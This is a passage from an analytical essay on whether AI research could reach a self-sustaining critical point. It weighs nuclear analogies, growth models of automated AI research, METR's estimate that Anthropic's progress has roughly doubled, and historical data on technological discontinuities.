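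A commenter on another copy of *But AI is Different*, who went by Luci and claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that if nobody can reason reliably about an unprecedented system, nobody can be confident that it will behave like past technologies either. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and that great uncertainty is a reason for caution when one of the possible outcomes is catastrophic. Luci is right about the uncertainty, but the case for caution also depends on what people would have to give up, which can't be settled by arguing about analogies.

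### Uses that don't need a close match

Much criticism of the nuclear comparison assumes that people want to copy nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, examines how researchers actually use the comparison. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the wider web, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. The review includes 43 English-language works that focus on AI risks or governance and explicitly draw on nuclear history or theory.

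These comparisons fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. In the first, the philosopher Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project to test the idea that developers could postpone safety work until just before they built a powerful AI. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets despite extreme security. Ord concluded that rivals would also be close behind any leading AI project, which would leave little time for safety work at the end.

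Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In it, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is also particularly great when the competitors are closely matched. They drew part of the model from the nuclear comparison, and their conclusions depend on whether the model fits AI.

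Proposals in the third area often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most researchers who examine the idea find serious problems with it, since software is harder to monitor than uranium and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some therefore suggest monitoring advanced chips, which are physical objects with few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues point out that this comparison also has limits, because chips aren't radioactive and would be harder to detect, and because controls on chips may do little to stop a trained model from spreading once somebody releases it.

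The fourth area is newer and more optimistic. It includes proposals to adapt nuclear liability law to AI. That law often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much the operator owes and requires insurance.

Hatz concludes that many of these uses don't rely on close similarity. For example, researchers can use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy to describe rivalry, including how rivalry over AI differs.

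This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the review can't show how often the comparison helps. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably excluded anyone who studied the comparison and decided it had nothing to offer. The review also didn't test whether the lessons were correct. Researchers might have noticed that software is hard to inspect even if they had never compared it to uranium.

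The defence also works better for policy than for prediction. A failed treaty can warn diplomats about mistakes even if AI and nuclear weapons have little in common. But using a nuclear pile to predict a sudden change in AI progress works only if the same mechanism produces the change in both. Hatz adds that history happens only once, so nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether comparisons change minds

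Sceptics worry about analogies partly because they expect them to sway people. An early experiment suggested that they do, even when the resemblance is irrelevant. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, and the coaches did so despite their professional experience. In another experiment, 42 political science students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant cues that recalled either Munich or Vietnam influenced their recommendations. These groups were very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

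In a better-known experiment from 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime to some people as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". According to LawAI, people who read about a beast favoured tougher law enforcement, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures modelled on public health. But a majority in both groups still preferred law enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority. Some later attempts to repeat the experiment failed to find the effect.

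*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments in which people were asked to predict real events, which neither of the earlier experiments did. Three of the four had hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In the first two, participants read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles or leniency at Munich had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read an invented newspaper article that described American policy towards Iran as either harsh or lenient, and estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for weapons. If people apply the lessons of history, those who had read about Munich should have thought this more likely under a lenient policy, and those who had read about Versailles more likely under a harsh one.

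Neither the first experiment, with 132 participants, nor the second, with 392, found a clear overall effect. In the second, however, participants who said they were less informed about current events leaned towards the lesson they had read, while those who said they were better informed leaned away from it. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, though neither shift was significant by itself.

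In the third experiment, 361 people read one of two accounts of American air strikes against Al-Qaeda in 1998. One group read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less from Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State. But in the paper's unadjusted averages the first group expected more, and the groups' similar starting views don't explain the reversal, so this result needs caution. The accounts made no clear difference to whether people expected a terrorist attack in Italy.

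Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each of two groups that differed by this much, the person from the higher group would have the higher score about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the effect was 0.24, which raises that figure to about 57%. This suggests that analogies matter most when people have little other information, as in much of the public debate about AI.

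Other studies have found somewhat larger effects on support for a policy. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites research in which a historical analogy moved opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. Shulman (2025) describes an experiment in which a comparison with disease strengthened people's belief that climate change requires action. Shulman also notes that sceptics can reject an analogy by stressing the differences, much as people do when they say AI is different.

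There is much less evidence about AI itself. Starting in May 2023, researchers asked more than 12,000 Americans for their own metaphors for AI. The answers show how people picture the technology, but not whether a new comparison would change their expectations. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about Chicago Pile-1 or the X-1 changes people's forecasts of AI progress. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same data on AI, telling some people the story of the pile and others the story of the X-1, and asking them all when they expect AI to start improving itself without help. If the effect were as small as the average Ghilani and colleagues found, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect it reliably.

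## Whether AI research has a critical point

Testing whether AI research has a critical point, as a nuclear pile does, requires something to count in place of fissions. The economist Charles Jones introduced a suitable model in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas. Researchers now apply it to AI software, meaning everything that improves an AI system except the chips it runs on.

### A model of research that feeds itself

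Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let L be research effort. In the model, A rises at a speed of

δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. Economists usually assume that λ is lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same fixed amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as A grows.

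Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, the growing AI workforce can't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth slows.

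The table shows the effect when β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20.2 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 times | 11.7 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 times | 8.6 years |
| 1.25 | 0.84 times | 5.2 years |

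At an r of 1.25, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 6.3 years. Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but requires a λ above 1 in the last two rows. With the more usual λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, r is still 1.25, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

Like the multiplication factor k of a pile, r has a critical value of 1, but the change around that value is much more gradual. The reaction in a pile with a k below 1 dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons, while AI software with an r of 0.8 still becomes 1,000 times as efficient in about 20 years. A change in k much smaller than 0.1 can determine whether a pile is nearly inactive or extremely active within seconds. Raising r from 0.95 to 1.05 cuts the time for ten doublings by only about a quarter, so a company could pass r = 1 and not notice for years.

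r may also change over time. Researchers may use up the easy ideas, which would raise β, or find a new approach with plenty of easy ideas, which would lower it. Progress might therefore speed up for several doublings and then slow down.

### Estimates of r

People can estimate r from research done by humans, before AI does all the research. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought's figure for chip research, about five, is a ratio of this kind.

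For software, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) draws on several records of progress. In one, OpenAI found that the best image recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that equally good programs had needed in 2012, which means efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in the field took 20 months to double, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3, but if it took 12 months, r would be 0.8.

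Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If they are right, the first AI systems able to do all AI research could produce much more advanced systems within months, without new chips. Whatever the value of r, progress would also jump at the start, because companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

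The result of this method depends heavily on what counts as effort. Researchers also use computing power to test their ideas, and companies have been buying more of it very quickly. If effort were measured by an input that doubles every six months, the same image recognition record would give a ratio of only 0.4. The records mostly show AI systems doing the same task with less computing power, but AI progress also includes new abilities, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge are much harder to measure.

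Eth and Davidson consider the supply of computing power for experiments one of the two main obstacles. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that doubling either one alone multiplies progress by about 1.4. If AI supplies more researchers but the number of experiments stays fixed, r is half what it would be if both could grow, so an r of 1.3 would drop to 0.65. But better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that requirement fell as fast as the computing power needed to run each AI researcher, r would return to 1.3. They think this is plausible because algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. It is less plausible for ideas that only work in very large models, because testing those ideas takes a lot of computing power.

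The other obstacle is training time, because extra researchers can't make use of a new model before it exists.

### Why the length of the loop matters

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that this delay changes what the model predicts. The usual equations treat progress as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately starts to help with the next one, which is why the equations can reach infinity on a definite date. In practice, an improvement can't help until AI systems have found it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", a term borrowed partly from nuclear physics.

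Suppose each trip around the loop takes three months. There will be 40 trips in ten years, and each will add a finite amount to A. So although A might grow faster than any exponential, it can't reach infinity on a particular date.

To do that, the length of each trip around the loop has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a limited time. Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if successive trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each trip is shorter than the last.

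Ord proves that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires exactly two things. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Bigger gains can't make up for a loop that shrinks too slowly, while quite small gains are enough if it shrinks fast. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 under the same condition as λ/β.)

In practice, the time each loop takes probably can't get close to zero. Ord notes that an AI agent can rewrite the tools and instructions around it in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. The quick loops will probably run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the research, settle into exponential growth at a steady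 but much faster rate, and finally level off.

This makes an infinite explosion less likely, but it doesn't make AI development safe. Even a tenfold speedup from automation would give the world a decade's worth of advances every year. The model may also understate what could happen. A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

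Ord also shows that without a theory of the curve's shape, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Fermi had such a theory, so he could extend the line on his graph to zero, but nobody has one for AI. An r above 1 over some range is still evidence for an explosion, but returns could fall later. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which should be easier than measuring intelligence because a company knows when each training run started and ended.

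### The case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If we treat the loop's current strength as r, it would be about 0.1 to 0.2. With β at 1, each doubling would take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the one before.

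AI progress has not slowed down like that. Naam argues that companies have kept up the pace by using exponentially more resources, because ideas keep getting harder to find. On this view, AI may have to improve just to keep progress from slowing, and would have to improve much more to speed it up. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns.

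The point about resources is the strongest. Chips, electricity and staff have all contributed to AI's recent progress, and a loop that depends on buying more of them can go only as fast as suppliers can deliver. But the effect of these resources is hard to separate from that of the software loop, since nobody has watched AI research continue for years with a fixed supply of chips. Naam says better data are needed and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

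One of Naam's arguments has already weakened. In an essay published in September 2026, Naam said there were no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic, and OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text also shows faster recent progress. But a faster pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, so Naam's main estimate could still be right.

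Salvaggio raises a different problem by asking what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An AI company's research depends on its models, but also on automated tests, computers and people who decide what to work on. Automating one part of this system doesn't mean the whole can improve itself.

Many recent gains in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well when a computer can tell whether an answer is right, but it helps much less with choosing a promising question or deciding that a project has failed. Salvaggio adds that an AI company's agents are copies trained in the same way, so they tend to converge on similar tasks, whereas a loop that keeps improving needs varied ideas.

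Salvaggio's evidence is the test in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and stuck with failing approaches.

This objection is to the model's assumption that research effort rises in line with A. If people still have to choose the experiments, doubling the number of AI engineers may do little more than add to the work waiting for a decision. The formula for r would not apply until AI could make those decisions too. But the agents' poor judgement in one test doesn't show that the gap will last, and AI research has more automatic scoring than most fields. A program can measure whether a new training method improves text prediction, even if it can't determine whether the method was worth trying.

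### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to the company's models.

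The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

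The result depends partly on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

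The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time increase in model size.

The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears to be. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in the usual ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A benchmark index has the same problem, because ten points near the top may not represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. "Twice as fast" therefore describes progress as measured by this index, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how well the findings apply to messier real-world work.

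### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's tentative estimate of 80% for AI's share applies only to the current acceleration, and METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too, and that extra computing power accounts for some of the progress. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if the company also doubled its computing power for experiments. Outsiders therefore can't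 work out how much AI has helped without knowing how much computing power Anthropic added.

Cotra calculates that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress by itself, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, so software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for software, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

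Other evidence gives lower figures. Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran the figure through several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

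The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says Anthropic redacted it, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz says they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify this. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

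Anthropic's public account was more definite than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

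### Present speed and the strength of the loop

The doubling at Anthropic is much better evidence of how fast AI research is going now than of the value of r. In the growth model, extra effort raises the rate of progress immediately, whatever the value of β. AI could therefore double the pace at a company where r is 0.8 just as easily as at one where r is 1.25. The difference appears later, when each further doubling takes longer at the company with the lower r.

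Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions. Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 Forethought report, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He splits the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better models to more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models brought a large increase in useful labour.
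- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Progress doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. A shortage could still set in later.
- **From more effort to better models.** This link looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

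Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way". His view of the middle link also depends on how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic added a lot, the doubling is weaker evidence that labour alone can speed up research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. One of their methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still reaches that point by the end of 2027. Their forecast of when AI can replace researchers therefore doesn't depend on r being above 1, though what happens afterward does.

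If METR finds next year that progress has sped up again, that alone won't show that r is above 1. While AI is still taking over research tasks from people, research effort can grow faster than A, because each new model does a larger share of the work as well as doing it better. This extra growth ends once AI does all the research. The clearest test of r would be to watch progress after that point with a fixed supply of chips. Estimates made before then have to come from the history of human research or from small experiments, and either could be a poor guide.

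Full automation of AI research would not be easy to manage even if r were below 1. Davidson expects it to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that, and he thinks the world couldn't handle that pace.

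## How often technologies jump

Growth models can't yet settle whether AI progress will speed up suddenly. Another kind of evidence is how often progress in other technologies has jumped. The research group AI Impacts counted jumps in trends ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature of superconductors, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the results.

### Measuring a jump in years

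The researchers picked something measurable, such as the height of the tallest structure in the world, and collected its records over time. At each new record they fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier ones and extended it. Then they worked out how many years the old trend would have needed to make up the difference. For a straight line, the calculation is

jump in years = (new record − forecast for that date) ÷ usual gain per year

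If a speed record usually rises by 10 mph a year and a new record beats the forecast by 200 mph, the jump equals 20 years of progress at the usual rate.

AI Impacts counted a jump of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years as a large one. Grace also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to fall outside any plausible extension of it. The project covered 37 trends by 2020 (38 by the count in its summary), and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities:

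| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | More than a week to a matter of hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | A working cable again, eight years after the first failed |
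| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times the speed of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York |
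| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to more than 90 degrees above absolute zero |

Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to mean much.

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic. In each case, a faster technology already existed but couldn't yet reach the other side. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, so 16 years of improvement in their speed counted towards the Atlantic record all at once. Missiles were an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile has to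 travel at roughly 8,000 mph to get across at all. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps depended more on what somebody wanted to build. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun let Germany shell Paris from 75 miles away, mainly to frighten people, and such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons relied on a chain reaction with a critical point, as in Fermi's pile.

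### Explosives and aircraft

Weight for weight, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT to roughly twice its power over about a thousand years. Then, in 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

The size of this jump in years depends on the shape of the earlier trend. On these round figures, explosives had doubled in power about every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take about 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years. If power had instead grown by the same amount each year, it would take about three million years.

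The choice of curve matters much more for the Great Eastern. Grace compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, and it was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the size of those warships had been following a steeper curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Like the population curve that von Foerster fitted a century later, this one stopped fitting the data before it reached infinity.

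AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and lists only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It came in 1956, nine years after Yeager broke the sound barrier, when a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so the jump was about 300 mph.

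AI Impacts left Yeager's flight out of this series because it counted only official records, which it understood to cover piloted aircraft that could take off under their own power. The X-1 flew in secret, and a bomber carried it into the air. Including it would make little difference, because it reached about 700 mph when the official record was about 651 mph, a gain of roughly three years' progress at the usual rate. When the official record passed the speed of sound in 1955, that wasn't a ten-year jump either.

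The sound barrier, the best-known threshold in aviation, therefore barely shows up in a graph of aircraft speed. Crossing it changed how air flowed over the wings and how the pilot had to steer, but the first plane to cross it was only slightly faster than earlier ones. If AI research has a critical point, passing it might barely show up in benchmark scores either.

The speed record also began to rise faster. From the Fairey Delta 2's flight until 1965, it rose by an average of 129 mph a year, about eight times the earlier rate. The 19-year jump alone would have kept the record 19 years ahead of the old trend. At the faster rate, the record gained another seven years on that trend every year, so within three years this had put it further ahead than the jump had.

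In Grace's data, 15 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in some measure of AI would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue.

### First versions that barely work

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts project, noticed that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. At that speed, a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the telegraph worked for only about a month. Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors concentrate on getting a device to work at all and neglect everything that would make it useful. For example, the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop was a modified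 bomber whose builders cared far more about range than about what it could carry.

If AI follows this pattern, the first system able to do something dangerous will probably do it badly, and people will have some time to react. The clearest exception Korzekwa found is nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly and in secret, and its materials were too scarce to use on weak prototypes. Korzekwa thinks lasers were at least as great an improvement on earlier light sources, but inventors could build one cheaply, so the first laser didn't have to be useful.

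Training a leading AI model is very expensive, which might push companies towards a sudden jump like that of the atomic bomb. But they can test their ideas on small models first. The bomb's designers couldn't test a small version, because a piece of uranium below critical mass doesn't explode at all.

### Problems with counting jumps

AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected had jumped. About 32% of them had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but Grace warns that this figure can only be an upper limit for technologies in general. Korzekwa drew on many of the same cases, so the patterns he found may not hold for technologies that developed more gradually, such as computers, guns and mobile phones.

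The estimated chance of a discontinuity in AI progress also depends heavily on whether you count years or new data points. The historical trends averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year each, which suggests a chance of about 0.4% over four years. Alternatively, 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind. OpenAI has published a measure of its progress for 13 models over about four years, and 13 data points at 1.4% each give a chance of about 17%. The two estimates differ so much because some of the historical trends went centuries between records, while AI companies set several a year.

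Whether a technology appears to jump also depends on the measure. A nuclear bomb was thousands of years ahead of other explosives in power by weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. Trends in the features of particular products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Someone could probably make AI progress look either abrupt or smooth by choosing a suitable measure.

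Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow-moving fields. If explosives double in power every 500 years, a new one only 15% stronger is a century ahead of the trend. A measure of AI that doubles every year would have to rise about a thousandfold in one step to be ten years ahead. AI could therefore change very abruptly by most people's standards without producing a discontinuity as large as those AI Impacts was looking for.

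It isn't clear that AI belongs with these technologies. The project examined two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial discontinuity in either. Progress in chess was so smooth that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead. But people expect a jump in AI mainly because AI could help to build its successors, which neither program could do.

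Knowing how a technology works can also justify departing from the historical average. By 1939, physicists knew roughly how much energy a uranium nucleus released when it split, so they could see that a bomb would far exceed any chemical explosive. They could not have learned this from a graph of earlier explosives. No one has a comparable measurement for AI, so the historical record is a reasonable but weak starting point.

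### The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most striking recent change in an AI trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that loss is the key thing to track because other AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

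Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's record, all tested on the same set of the company's own code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that point and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

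AI Impacts' method converts this change into years of progress at the earlier rate. Between February and late November the second line falls by about 0.12, which is more than five years of progress. A discontinuity requires ten years, so the drop would be too small even if it had all come in one release, and it was spread over several models. The rate of progress did change, and by a large amount for a trend that was only about four years old.

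Part of the contrast comes from how little the loss improved beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's view, the company applied its accumulated improvements to much larger training runs, and the pace of research need not have changed. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but thinks it should be the default unless another explanation proves better.

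A rough calculation supports part of this argument. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for recent models, or a little under 0.06 a year on average. The recent pace is less than three times that average, though the average includes the recent models. Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also fits the argument. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up the backlog, but the fast pace could last if AI is speeding up the research itself.

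The shape of the curve may also come from the way OpenAI measured loss, as Toby Ord suspects. The test set is small, and newer models may predict code better simply because companies now train them on more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the second concern on models that anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and other material were closely related, so the use of code probably doesn't explain much.

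A bigger limitation is that loss measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov compared 19 downloadable reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and estimated that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. This is about half the rate at which the best downloadable models are improving. If the proportion is similar for the leading companies' models, a graph of loss misses about half of their progress.

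### Capability scores over the same period

If better prediction led directly to better performance, capability scores should have started rising faster in early 2026 as well. Techkoll reports that METR found no such change in either the Epoch index or METR's own index. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this ability may have improved at different times from loss.

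Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show an acceleration, and the switch to reasoning models appears as both a single jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

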